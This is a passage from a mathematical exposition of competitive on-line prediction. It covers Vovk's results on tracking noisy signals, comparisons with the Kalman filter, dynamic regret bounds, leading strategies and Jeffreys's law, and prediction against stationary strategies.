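Summing the identity over n shows that the total tracking error, Σ(μ_n − θ_n)², equals Predictor's regret against Θ plus the sum of the cross terms 2ξ_n(μ_n − θ_n). Neither μ_n nor θ_n depends on ξ_n, so each cross term has mean zero given the past. The expected total tracking error therefore equals the expected regret against Θ.

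For a bound that holds with high probability, Vovk applies Hoeffding's inequality to the cross terms. If R is an upper bound on the total regret against Θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

S/N ≤ R/N + 8Y² √(2 ln(1/δ)) / √N.

For signals in the Sobolev space W^{s,p} on [0, 1], with p ≥ 2 and s > 1/p, R/N is of order N^(−1/p). For Hölder continuous signals of order s below 1/2, it is of order N^(−s+ε).

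The confidence term can be much smaller. Given the past, ξ_n lies in an interval of length 2Y, so the size of each cross term is proportional to |μ_n − θ_n|, and the cross terms fluctuate little when Predictor tracks the signal well. The exponential moments behind Hoeffding's inequality show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum is at most S/2 + 4Y² ln(1/δ). Moving S/2 to the other side gives

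S ≤ 2R + 8Y² ln(1/δ).

The confidence term in the average error now shrinks as 1/N, at the price of doubling the regret term.

For a signal of norm 1 in the space H¹([0, 1]), with Y = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, Vovk's bound on the average error is about 25.7/√N, which falls below 0.1 after roughly 66,000 observations. With the smaller confidence term and the sharper constant for the kernel strategy, 4,700 observations are enough.

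### Signals that react to earlier noise

Vovk allows Reality to choose each new piece of the signal Θ after seeing all the earlier noise, so Θ does not have to be fixed before the game begins. Suppose a heater responds to an unreliable thermometer. A reading that is too high switches the heater off, and the room then cools. The true temperature therefore depends on earlier measurement errors, and a model in which the temperature curve is independent of the noise would be wrong.

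The proof still works, because the regret bound covers every rule at once, including the one that Reality has completed by the end of the game. For the cross terms to average out, Reality only has to choose θ_n before ξ_n occurs. Otherwise θ_n could be correlated with the coming noise, as the rule fitted to coin tosses was, and the cross terms would no longer average out. The completed path must also have a moderate norm, since the bound depends on that norm. Vovk notes that a clean formal version seems to require game-theoretic probability, though standard probability theory comes close.

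### The Kalman filter

The standard method for this problem is the Kalman filter, which dates from the 1960s and assumes a model of the signal. In Vovk's version, the signal is a random process whose rate of change is a linear function of its current value plus Brownian noise, with known coefficients. The observation errors are independent Gaussian variables with known variance σ². Under these assumptions, the filter computes the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

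Suppose the signal is c times a Brownian motion that starts at 0. After each observation, the filter updates its estimate μ_n of θ_n and the variance γ_n of the estimate's error as follows.

1. Move the estimate part of the way towards the observation: μ_{n+1} = μ_n + (y_n − μ_n) γ_n/(σ² + γ_n).
2. Update the variance: γ_{n+1} = γ_n + c²/N − γ_n²/(σ² + γ_n).

The signal's movement during one step adds c²/N to the variance, and the observation removes the last term. The variance stops growing when the two are equal, which happens at

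γ = (c² + √(c⁴ + 4c²σ²N)) / (2N),

slightly above cσ/√N. For c = σ² = 1 and N = 100, the limit is 0.105.

| Round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance γ_n | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.101 | 0.105 |

The error starts small because the filter is given the signal's starting point. It reaches three quarters of its limit after √N = 10 rounds, and its average over all 100 rounds is about 0.098. Near the limit, each observation moves the estimate by about 9.5 per cent of the difference between the two, so observations much more than ten rounds old have little influence. A plain average of the last 17 observations has an expected squared error of 0.121, 15 per cent above the optimum.

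The paths of a diffusion, a process driven by Brownian motion, are almost surely Hölder continuous of every order below 1/2. Vovk's guarantee for such a signal is therefore of order N^(−1/2+ε), slightly weaker than the Kalman filter's N^(−1/2), but it requires much less knowledge.

| | Kalman filter | Vovk's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Linear random process with known coefficients | Any path of moderate norm, which may react to earlier noise |
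| Noise | Independent, Gaussian, with known variance | Mean zero given the past |
| Range of values | Unlimited | Known limits −Y and Y |
| What the user chooses | The coefficients and σ² | Y and a function space |
| Average error for a diffusion | Order N^(−1/2), the smallest possible | Order N^(−1/2+ε), with a large constant |

The filter keeps part of its guarantee when the noise is not Gaussian. According to *Worst-case Prediction Performance Analysis of the Kalman Filter* (2016), it is still the best linear unbiased estimator, provided the user knows the variances and the noise terms are independent of one another and of the starting state. Engineers also apply the filter to non-linear systems, using a linear approximation that they keep updating. Vovk expects his strategy to need a similar adjustment in practice, with the interval [−Y, Y] changing slowly as data come in.

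### What the filter implies for worst-case regret

The Kalman filter's optimality also limits what any on-line strategy can guarantee. Suppose Reality draws the competing rule D at random, as c times a Brownian path, and adds Gaussian noise to produce the outcomes. No strategy can estimate D(n/N) better than the filter. Since expected regret equals expected tracking error, every strategy has expected average regret of at least about cσ/√N against D. Outcomes must stay in [−Y, Y], so Vovk makes c and σ small enough that Reality rarely has to truncate one.

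Almost every path drawn this way is Hölder continuous of order 1/2 − ε. So no strategy can guarantee an average regret of order N^(−1/2−ε) against all such rules, and Vovk's rate is essentially the best possible for s near 1/2. With Y = 1, c = 0.2, σ = 0.15 and N = 10,000, this argument gives a lower bound of only about 3 on the total regret, while the coin-tossing argument gives about 100 for s = 1/2.

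### Fractional Brownian motion

In 2005, without the coin-tossing argument, Vovk suggested that fractional Brownian motion might give a matching lower bound for rougher rules if someone found the equivalent of the Kalman filter for it. In this process, the variance of the change over a time t is t^(2h), where h determines how smooth the paths are. A matching lower bound would have to show that even the best filter has an error of order N^(−h).

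A simple moving average rules this out. Let σ² = 1, and estimate θ_n by the average of the last k observations. The expected squared difference between θ_n and the average of the last k true values is at most (k/N)^(2h), and averaging reduces the noise variance to 1/k. The expected squared error is therefore at most

(k/N)^(2h) + 1/k.

The two terms are equal when k = N^(2h/(2h+1)), and the error is then of order N^(−2h/(2h+1)). When h is below 1/2, this error is smaller than N^(−h). For example, with h = 1/4 and a million observations, k = 100 gives an error of at most 0.02, whereas N^(−h) is 0.032. The optimal filter does at least as well, so for h below 1/2 its error on fractional Brownian motion shrinks faster than the worst-case rate.

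The result that Vovk lacked now exists. Chigansky and Kleptsyna (2016), in *Exact asymptotics in eigenproblems for fractional Brownian covariance operators*, derived the long-run error of the optimal filter for fractional Brownian motion in white noise, the continuous-time version of independent errors. For N observations with noise variance σ², it corresponds to an error of about

(Γ(2h+1) sin(πh))^(1/(2h+1)) / sin(π/(2h+1)) · (σ²/N)^(2h/(2h+1)),

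where Γ is the gamma function. At h = 1/2 this is σ/√N, in agreement with the Kalman filter. The next table uses σ² = 1 and N = 1,000,000.

| Index h | Error of the optimal filter | N^(−h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The gap arises because a true signal has to take its value before the noise occurs, unlike the rule fitted to the coin tosses.

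Vovk's corollary is therefore not the best guarantee for tracking rough signals. If |Θ(t) − Θ(u)| is at most L|t − u|^s, a moving average over k observations has an expected squared error of at most 2L²(k/N)^(2s) + 2σ²/k, even if the signal reacts to earlier noise. The factor 2 allows for any correlation between the signal's movements and the noise. Choosing the best k gives the rate N^(−2s/(2s+1)) but requires knowing s. Chigansky and Kleptsyna (2024), in *Asymptotic analysis in problems with fractional processes*, note that this is the best possible rate for Hölder continuous signals in white noise and the rate of the optimal filter for fractional Brownian motion.

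### Signals that jump

Moving averages do badly when a mostly steady signal sometimes jumps. Let C be the total variation of the signal, Σ|θ_n − θ_{n−1}|. A single jump from 0 to 1 has C = 1, and so does a steady rise from 0 to 1. In the first section's threshold game, Reality chose the x_n to approach the jump, but here the x_n are times in a fixed order.

Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, studied this problem with independent noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Unlike Vovk's Reality, their adversary must fix the whole signal before the first observation. The forecaster knows N and σ but not C. They found a method whose total squared error is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

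N^(1/3) C^(2/3) σ^(4/3) + θ_1² + Σ(θ_n − θ_{n−1})² + σ².

The first term comes from jumps too small to detect. Suppose the signal makes m evenly spaced jumps of size C/m. An average over the N/m observations between consecutive jumps has a standard deviation of σ√(m/N). If C/m is about this size, the forecaster cannot reliably tell a jump from noise, and it loses about σ² on each stretch between jumps. This happens when m is about (NC²/σ²)^(1/3), so the total loss is about N^(1/3)C^(2/3)σ^(4/3).

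A moving average has a larger error even when the signal makes only one obvious jump. With N = 10,000, σ = 1 and a jump of height 1 halfway through, a window of k observations adds about N/k to the total error because of the noise and k/3 because of the jump. The best window is 173 observations, which gives a total error of about 115. A forecaster who averaged all the observations, but knew to restart after the jump, would have a total error of about 19.

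Baby and Wang show that every linear forecaster has a worst-case error of order √N. A forecaster is linear if each forecast is a fixed weighted sum of the earlier observations. Gradient descent with restarts at fixed times is linear, and the Kalman filter for a fixed model is too, because its weights do not depend on the observations.

Their method, ARROWS, lets the data determine when to restart.

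1. It forecasts the average of the observations since the last restart.
2. After each new observation, it applies a Haar wavelet transform, which compares the averages of neighbouring blocks at many scales. It shrinks each difference towards zero by an amount well above anything that noise alone would normally produce, and sets smaller differences to zero.
3. From the remaining differences, it calculates a lower estimate of how much the signal has varied since the restart. If this exceeds about σ/√k, where k is the number of observations since then, it starts a new average.

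The threshold σ/√k is the standard deviation of an average of k observations, so the method restarts when the signal's movement begins to outweigh the noise. The total computing time is of order N log N. The same method, unchanged, also attains the best possible rates for the discrete Sobolev and Hölder classes that Baby and Wang consider.

Forecasting a signal can be harder than estimating it afterwards from all the data. Even without noise, a forecaster cannot foresee a jump, so its loss is the square of the jump's size. In the worst case these losses add up to C², which exceeds the first term of the bound when the total variation C is above about σN^(1/4), or 10 when N = 10,000 and σ = 1. If the signal also stays between −B and B, the jumps add at most order BC to the loss.

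### Tracking without assumptions about the noise

Later work removed the noise model. Dynamic regret compares Predictor's loss with that of an arbitrary sequence u_1, …, u_N instead of a fixed rule. Baby and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, proved a bound of order N^(1/3)C^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the total variation of the competing sequence. The bound holds for squared loss on a bounded range, and Predictor does not need to know C. For single-number forecasts, the best earlier bound was of order √(NC). With C = 1 and a million rounds, the new rate is 100 and the earlier one is 1,000.

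A method with low regret on every interval of rounds typically starts new forecasters at different times and mixes them, so that a recent one can take over after a change. *An Optimal Reduction of TV-Denoising to Adaptive Online Learning* (Baby, Zhao and Wang, 2021) applies this idea to noisy data, with a computing time of order N log N for N observations.

For squared loss, an idea from *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) leads to a short proof. It replaces the competitor u_n by a random competitor U_n that changes only occasionally but has mean u_n in every round. Because

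E(y_n − U_n)² = (y_n − u_n)² + Var(U_n),

the replacement increases the expected loss only by the variance. One way to build U_n is to round every u_n up or down to a multiple of some number h, with the same random cut-off throughout the game. The variance is then at most h²/4, and the expected number of changes is at most C/h. A Predictor with regret of order log N on every interval has total regret of order

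(1 + C/h) log N + Nh².

The best h is about (C/N)^(1/3), which gives N^(1/3)C^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Predictor never uses h, so it does not need to know C.

This bound also improves the guarantee for signals that depend on earlier noise. Inserting it into S ≤ 2R + 8Y² ln(1/δ) gives an average tracking error of order (C/N)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors and a term of order 1/N. The noise only has to have mean zero given the past, and the outcomes have to stay in [−Y, Y].

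When forecasts have several coordinates, low regret on every interval does not always guarantee dynamic regret of order N^(1/3)C^(2/3), where C now limits the total distance the competitor travels. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, construct quadratic losses and decisions with regret at most 1 on every interval but dynamic regret of order C^(3/5)N^(2/5). The shape of the set that contains the decisions causes this larger regret. Wang, Zhao and Zhou restore the N^(1/3)C^(2/3) rate by running the interval method on a larger ball with modified losses and converting its decisions back to the original set.

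The rate also depends on the dimension d when the competitor is a list of d drifting coefficients, as in linear regression. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* that the best possible factor multiplying N^(1/3)C^(2/3) is d^(1/3), up to logarithms, when N is at least of order d² and C is at most of order N/d². The best earlier bounds had a factor of d^(2/3), so for 1,000 coefficients the factor falls from 100 to 10. Their lower bound holds even if the loss in each round depends on only one coefficient.

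Signals with steady trends allow faster rates. A straight line that rises far has a large total variation, but its slope never changes. *Second Order Path Variationals in Non-Stationary Online Learning* measures changes in slope instead, which lowers the exponent of N from 1/3 to 1/5 for competitors made of a few straight pieces. Wang and colleagues extend their method to changes of any fixed order. *Adaptive Online Estimation of Piecewise Polynomial Trends*, by Baby and Wang, had already treated noisy observations of signals made of polynomial pieces.

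Regret grows faster when the noise often produces extreme errors. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) considers general convex losses when Predictor sees only a noisy slope of the loss in each round. The noise has a finite p-th moment, but its variance may be infinite. For p between 1 and 2 and a competitor that moves a fixed total distance, the best possible regret after N rounds is of order N^(1/p). For a million rounds, N^(1/p) is 10,000 when p = 1.5, compared with 1,000 when the variance is finite (p = 2). The paper's algorithm achieves this rate without being given p, the size of the noise or the distance the competitor moves.

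## When good forecasts must approach the true expectations

A forecaster who tracks a signal through noise with low regret ends up close to the signal on average. The same reasoning applies whenever outcomes scatter around a true expectation. When the outcomes are not random, there is no true expectation to approach, but part of the reasoning still shows that two forecasters with low losses must approach each other.

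### Leading strategies

In *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* (2006), Vovk studies strategies with a stronger property than low regret. A strategy is leading if the loss of every rival of moderate norm is close to the leader's loss plus the squared distance between their forecasts. Let μ_n be the leader's forecasts and φ_n those of a rival F, which may be a rule or a strategy, in an RKHS with embedding constant c. Vovk proved that Predictor has a strategy for which

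|Σ (y_n − μ_n)² + Σ (μ_n − φ_n)² − Σ (y_n − φ_n)²| ≤ 2Y √(c² + 1) (‖F‖ + Y) √N

for every N and every F in the space, whatever Reality does. The right-hand side is the regret bound from the section on Hilbert spaces.

The proof uses the kernel strategy unchanged. The expression inside the absolute value equals 2 Σ φ_n e_n − 2 Σ μ_n e_n, where e_n = y_n − μ_n is the leader's error. The strategy already ensures that |Σ φ_n e_n| is at most Y √(c² + 1) ‖F‖ √N and |Σ μ_n e_n| is at most Y² √(c² + 1) √N, and doubling the sum of these two limits gives the bound. When c is at least 1, the sharper bound 2Yc √(‖F‖² + Y²) √N carries over in the same way. The regret proof used the same identity but dropped the squared distance.

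A regret bound rules out a rival doing much better than Predictor, but it gives no estimate of how much worse a rival will do. If Predictor uses a leading strategy, we can calculate the rival's extra loss from the two sets of forecasts, up to the √N term, without seeing the outcomes.

Suppose that the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1 for 10,000 rounds and that the class contains only constant rules, with the absolute value of the constant as the norm. The kernel strategy forecasts 0, 0.68, −0.30, 0.24 and then smaller and smaller numbers, and its total loss is about 10,200. The constant rule 0.5 loses 0.25 and 2.25 in turn, or 12,500 in total. The squared differences between its forecasts and the kernel strategy's add up to about 2,500. Adding this to the kernel strategy's loss gives about 12,700, which exceeds the constant rule's actual loss by about 200, within the sharper bound of 224.

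Low regret alone does not make a strategy leading. On the same sequence, a strategy that happened to forecast half of every outcome would lose only 0.25 per round, far less than any constant rule. But the constant 0 loses 1 per round, while this strategy's loss plus its squared distance from 0 is only 0.5, so it is not leading. Vovk notes that defensive forecasting produces leading strategies automatically, and that it is unclear whether other methods can. He also proves a version for the Banach spaces of rougher rules, where the error term grows as N^(1−1/p).

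If the outcome had expectation μ_n, the expected loss of forecasting φ_n would be (μ_n − φ_n)² higher than that of forecasting μ_n. The losses of the benchmark rules therefore look as if the leader's forecasts were the true expectations, even if no true expectations exist. For outcomes 0 and 1, Perdomo and Recht prove a closely related two-sided result, that the total loss of each benchmark rule stays within order √N of what it would be on average if each outcome were 1 with the forecast probability.

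### When the true expectations exist

Now let y_n = φ_n + ξ_n, where the noise ξ_n has mean zero given everything before the outcome. The strategy F then forecasts the true conditional expectation. Vovk shows that F leads every other strategy. If μ_n are the forecasts of any strategy with values in [−Y, Y], then with probability at least 1 − δ

|Σ (y_n − φ_n)² + Σ (φ_n − μ_n)² − Σ (y_n − μ_n)²| ≤ 4Y² √(2 ln(2/δ)) √N.

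The absolute value is that of the sum of the cross terms 2ξ_n(μ_n − φ_n), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it, as in the case of noisy signals. The bound contains no norm because nobody chooses a strategy after seeing the noise.

Suppose that F also belongs to the RKHS and that μ_n are the forecasts of the leading strategy. Each of the two now leads the other. The leader's loss should be lower than F's by about their squared distance, and F's loss should be lower than the leader's by the same amount. Both can hold only if the distance is small. Adding the two inequalities removes the losses, and subtracting them removes the distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance and the difference between the losses are therefore both at most

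Y √(c² + 1) (‖F‖ + Y) √N + 2Y² √(2 ln(2/δ)) √N.

For H¹([0, 1]) with Y = 1, ‖F‖ = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the average squared distance is at most about 8.5/√N. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.085, or a typical error of 0.29.

The treatment of cross terms in the section on noisy signals improves this considerably. Let S be the total squared distance and B the sharper bound for leading strategies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cross terms add up to at most S/2 + 4Y² ln(1/δ), so

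2S ≤ B + S/2 + 4Y² ln(1/δ), and hence S ≤ (2/3)B + (8/3)Y² ln(1/δ).

This is one third of the bound that the regret guarantee alone gave in that section.

| Rounds | Vovk's bound on the average squared distance | Bound with the improved cross terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0022 |

To bring the average below 0.1, the improved bound needs about 620 rounds, compared with 4,700 for the regret guarantee.

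On random data, the leading property only improves the constants. Because F leads every strategy, any strategy whose loss is not much higher than F's must make similar forecasts. A method with regret of order N^(1/3) on H¹([0, 1]) comes within an average squared distance of order N^(−2/3) of the true expectations, which for large N is closer than F is guaranteed to come.

### Statements and decisions

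In *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006), Vovk classifies forecasts by how people judge them. A forecast can be a decision, which is neither true nor false and is judged by its loss. In Thomas Cover's investment game, for example, the "forecast" is how an investor divides capital among stocks, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the capital's growth. A forecast can also be a statement about Reality that we can test and reject as false. Forecasts that only have to match observed frequencies lie between the two.

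The author and critics of a statement should agree in advance on how to test it. One kind of test assigns the outcomes a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the statement is true. In that case, the probability of a score of 20 or more is at most 1/20, so a score that high is a reason to reject the statement. The score can be the final capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at the forecaster's odds.

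In the result on random outcomes, the φ_n are statements and the μ_n are decisions. We can use the inequality to test the statements. Suppose someone states that every outcome has expectation 0, with Y = 1 and N = 10,000. A rival who always forecasts 0.3 should then lose about 900 more than a forecaster who always forecasts 0, and the bound allows a deviation of 1,086 from that difference at 95 per cent confidence. If the rival instead loses 300 less, the deviation is 1,200 and we reject the statement.

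A forecast can pass a test without being true. Leonid Levin proved in 1976 that, for any test in a broad class, there is a probability forecast for the whole sequence that passes the test whatever the outcomes are. Levin's forecasts are not computable, but defensive forecasting achieves something similar for simpler tests.

### Jeffreys's law

In 1984, Philip Dawid gave the name "Jeffreys's law" to the principle that two successful forecasters must end up making similar predictions. He based it on what he called an "admittedly distorted interpretation" of a remark by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a theorem of this type about two probability models in 1962. If every event that is impossible under the second model is also impossible under the first, the two models' forecasts for the entire future converge, with probability one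 under the first model. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, removes this condition by using bets. Unless two forecasters' forecasts converge, a gambler can become arbitrarily rich at the expense of at least one of them.

*Logic of subjective probability* (2023) considers a gambler who bets separately against two forecasters, each predicting one step ahead, and starts with capital 1 against each. In each round, let P(y) and Q(y) be the forecasters' probabilities for outcome y, and let H = Σ √(P(y)Q(y)), summed over the possible outcomes. H is 1 when the forecasts agree and smaller when they differ. The gambler can bet so that the geometric mean of the two capitals is multiplied by exactly 1/H in every round.

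Suppose one forecaster always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain and a second always gives 60 per cent, so that H is about 0.995. If it rains, the gambler's capital against the first forecaster grows by 10.1 per cent and the capital against the second shrinks by 8.2 per cent. If it stays dry, the first capital shrinks by 10.1 per cent and the second grows by 12.4 per cent. After 1,000 days the geometric mean of the two capitals is 160, whatever the weather, so at least one of them has reached 160. The gambler doesn't need to know in advance which forecaster is wrong.

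For decisions, the argument uses the mean of two forecasts, whose squared loss equals the average of their losses minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. If F and G both did almost as well as Predictor but made very different forecasts, their mean (F + G)/2 would have a much smaller total loss than either, which would violate the bound on Predictor's regret. Let E be the average amount by which the total losses of F and G exceed Predictor's, and let R be the bound on Predictor's regret against the mean. Then the total squared distance between F and G is at most 4(E + R).

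In H¹([0, 1]) with Y = 1 and N = 10,000, the sharper regret bound is 324. If two rules of norm 1 each lose at most 100 more than Predictor, the total squared distance between their forecasts is therefore at most 1,696, or 0.17 per round. This holds for any outcomes and for any strategy with this regret bound. If Predictor uses a leading strategy, each rule's forecasts are also at a total squared distance of at most 424 from Predictor's.

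In *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, Dawid and Vovk (2009) avoid norms by adding a third forecaster, who sees both forecasts and then announces their mean. If the two forecasts differ by 0.2 in each of 10,000 rounds, the mean's total squared loss is 100 less than the average of the two forecasters' totals. For bounded outcomes and squared loss, Dawid and Vovk combine this idea with the aggregating algorithm to show that either the squared differences between the two forecasters' predictions have a finite sum, or the third forecaster's advantage over a particular one of them grows without limit.

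The argument works only if the comparison class contains the mean. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to machine-learning models trained on independent samples. The average of two neural networks with n internal nodes is a network with 2n nodes, so the bound on the difference between their predictions depends on how much doubling the size would reduce the smallest achievable error. If the smallest achievable mean squared error is 0.200 with n nodes and 0.195 with 2n, the mean squared difference between two n-node networks that both achieve 0.200 is at most 0.02. The two networks can make similar predictions even if both are inaccurate, as long as doubling their size would barely reduce the error.

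### Where the forecasts can still be wrong

The bounds on closeness apply to totals over the rounds already played. After 10,000 rounds, the improved bound above allows the leader's forecasts to differ from the true expectation by 1 in about 220 of the rounds, if they are exact in all the others. If fewer than 220 signals fell in some part of the interval, all the forecasts there may be that wrong. The bounds also do not cover the next forecast, although for independent draws, averaging the successive rules gives a risk bound.

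The guarantee is too weak to be useful when F has a large norm. For example, a sine curve with ten full waves on [0, 1] has norm 44, and after 10,000 rounds the improved bound on the forecasts' average squared distance from the curve is 0.68. If the signals are evenly spread, always forecasting 0 gives an average squared distance of only 0.5.

If the true expectation lies outside the class, the leader need not approach it. The two inequalities together imply that the leader is still about as close to the true expectation as any rule of moderate norm in the class, up to terms of order √N. In the alternating example, the true expectation given the past is the next outcome itself, but the leader's forecasts stay near 0, the closest constant, which is wrong by 1 in every round. Predictor could include the previous outcome in the signal, which would allow a rule that forecasts the opposite of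 that outcome.

The true expectation can also depend on how we describe the data. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two worlds in which the only signal is the date. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, someone chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. No record of the weather can distinguish the two. The closeness bound is useful in the first world, where the true rule is constant, but not in the second, where the rule jumps from day to day and has an enormous norm.

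Roth and colleagues also give a procedure for reconciling two models. It finds a large group of cases for which the models predict different average outcomes, measures the true average and corrects a model that was wrong. Each correction reduces that model's squared error, so the process ends after a limited number of steps with models that agree on almost all cases. The models may agree before they are accurate, and we can infer nothing about a particular person in the remaining 1 per cent from agreement on the other 99 per cent.

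### Other loss functions

Vovk extends leading strategies to two families of losses. The first consists of Bregman divergences, which have the form

d(y, μ) = Ψ(y) − Ψ(μ) − Ψ′(μ)(y − μ)

for a strictly convex function Ψ with derivative Ψ′. This is the gap at y between Ψ and its tangent at μ, and Ψ(y) = y² gives the squared loss. The rival's extra loss is now approximately Σ d(μ_n, φ_n), and the error term is again of order √N but depends on the norm of Ψ′(F) instead of F.

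The second family consists of strictly proper scoring rules for outcomes 0 and 1, under which only the true probability minimizes expected loss. One example is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Under this loss, if the leader always forecasts 0.5 and a rival always forecasts 0.9, the rival loses about 0.51 more per round. If they swap forecasts, the difference is 0.37.

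In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a counterpart for examples drawn from a fixed distribution. They prove that two properties of a predictor are equivalent for the losses of generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The first is that the losses look as if the outcomes came from the predicted probabilities. The second is a Pythagorean theorem for the corresponding Bregman divergence, similar to Vovk's relation between the leader, the rival and the outcomes.

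In 2006 Vovk asked whether any other losses allow leading strategies. The general question still seems to be open, but examples exclude some losses. Suppose the loss is the absolute error and each outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Every forecast in [−1, 1] then has an expected loss of 1, so always forecasting 1 and always forecasting −1 both do as well in expectation as any leading strategy. A leading strategy would have to be close to both, which is impossible. Dawid and Vovk use a similar coin example to rule out the strongest form of Jeffreys's law for this loss, though they prove a weaker form.

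The loss (y − μ)⁴ fails for a different reason, which is that the two forecasts alone don't determine the extra loss. If the outcomes are fair tosses between −1 and 1, a leader must stay near 0, where the expected loss is 1. The constant forecast 1 has an expected loss of 8, so its extra loss is 7 per round. If every outcome is 0, a leader must again stay near 0, but the extra loss of the constant forecast 1 is only 1 per round.

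With only two possible outcomes, the fourth power causes no such difficulty. If the outcomes are 0 and 1 and the probability of 1 is 0.8, the best forecast is about 0.61. Different probabilities have different best forecasts, so Predictor can announce the probability instead, and the loss, computed from the corresponding forecast, becomes a strictly proper scoring rule.

According to *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), if the outcomes can take many values, then under mild conditions Bregman divergences are the only losses for which the best forecast is always the expectation. For other losses, Vovk suggests looking for two measures of distance, one giving a lower limit on the rival's extra loss and the other an upper limit. In the fourth-power example, these limits would have to allow for extra losses of both 1 and 7 at the same pair of forecasts.

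## Outcomes that depend on the past

When outcomes alternate between 1 and −1, constant rules do badly, but a forecaster who always predicts the opposite of the last outcome makes no errors after the first round. Regret measures performance against such a forecaster only if the benchmark class includes strategies that use past outcomes.

### Limited memory and stationarity

Vovk calls a strategy Markov of order k if its forecast depends only on the current signal and on the signals and outcomes of the last k rounds. A prediction rule has order 0, and a strategy that forecasts the opposite of the last outcome has order 1. A strategy has limited memory if it has order k for some finite k.

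If k is fixed, Predictor needs no new method, because it can treat the last k rounds as part of the signal. This raises the dimension of the signal, which weakens the regret bound. For example, a Lipschitz function of the last ten outcomes has ten variables, and the best general regret bound for such functions grows as N^0.9.

A stationary strategy may use the whole past but not the number of the round. Vovk defines it by having Reality announce an infinite past at the start of the game. If there is no past, a placeholder symbol fills the empty positions. The strategy is one fixed function of everything up to the current signal. For example, it could forecast a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting from the latest. The plain average of the outcomes since round 1 is not stationary, because it depends on when the game began.

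Vovk's main theorem assumes that signals and outcomes come from compact metric spaces, that forecasts come from a compact convex set, and that the loss is continuous and is convex in the forecast. Under these assumptions, Predictor has a strategy whose average regret against every continuous stationary strategy has an upper limit of at most zero, whatever signals and outcomes Reality chooses. Squared loss on [−Y, Y] with signals in [0, 1] meets these assumptions.

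Continuity here implies that the distant past has little influence: for every ε there is a k such that changing anything more than k rounds old moves the forecast by at most ε. There is therefore a countable list of continuous strategies that approximates every continuous strategy arbitrarily closely, and Predictor can mix the strategies in the list. Vovk proves a similar theorem for bounded sequences in Euclidean spaces, which are not compact. Predictor doesn't have to know the bound, because it can switch to a larger compact set whenever Reality leaves the current one.

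The theorem would be false for discontinuous strategies. Suppose Y = 1 and Reality chooses the nth outcome to have absolute value n/(n + 1) and the opposite sign to the forecast. Predictor's average loss is then at least about 1 in the long run. But every outcome has a different absolute value, so the previous outcome determines the round number. Once the outcomes are known, we can define an order 1 strategy that maps each outcome to the next one and makes no errors after round 1.

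### Stationary strategies in a changing environment

The stationarity requirement applies to the competing strategies and does not restrict Reality's behaviour. Vovk argues that the requirement is natural even if the environment keeps changing, because the starting point of a time scale is usually arbitrary. Stationary strategies can still exploit trends and one-off events. The forecast 2y_{n−1} − y_{n−2} is exact when the outcomes follow a straight line, and a strategy can take account of the season if the signal includes the date. If the outcomes are −1 for 500 rounds and 1 afterwards, a strategy that repeats the last outcome makes only one error after the first round.

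Predictor's strategy is not stationary, because it has to add up every competitor's losses from round 1. Vovk shows that this is sometimes unavoidable, but his argument applies to forecasts on a circle, not to forecasts in an interval. A different argument works for the interval [−1, 1]. Let D be any continuous stationary strategy, and choose k so that outcomes more than k rounds old change its forecasts by at most 0.1. Let D_k be the strategy that replaces those old outcomes by 0 and then forecasts as D would. Reality plays −1 whenever D_k forecasts zero or more, and 1 otherwise, so D loses at least 0.81 on every round. Each outcome is then a function of the previous k outcomes. Since only finitely many strings of k outcomes are possible, some continuous order k strategy agrees with this function on all of them and loses nothing after the first k rounds.

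### The best achievable loss on a stationary ergodic process

A random process is stationary if a shift in time leaves its probabilities unchanged, and ergodic if long-run averages along almost every path equal the expected values. Let φ_n be the conditional expectation of y_n given the current signal and the infinite past, and let

L* = E(y_n − φ_n)².

Paul Algoet proved that, with probability one, no strategy has a long-run average loss below L*, as Biau, Bleakley and colleagues (2008) explain in *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series*. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) describes L* as the variance of the innovation, which is the outcome minus its expectation given the past. If y_n = 0.8y_{n−1} + ξ_n, where the ξ_n are independent and uniform on [−0.2, 0.2], the innovation is ξ_n and L* is about 0.013, while always forecasting 0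 gives a long-run average loss of about 0.037.

For bounded outcomes, Vovk's theorem leads to a strategy that reaches L* on every stationary ergodic process.

1. For any ε > 0, some continuous limited-memory strategy D is within ε of φ_n in mean square, even if φ_n is a discontinuous function of the past.
2. The innovation has mean zero given the past, so the expected loss of D is at most L* + ε.
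3. By ergodicity, the average loss of D converges to its expected loss.
4. Predictor's average loss eventually exceeds that of D by at most ε.

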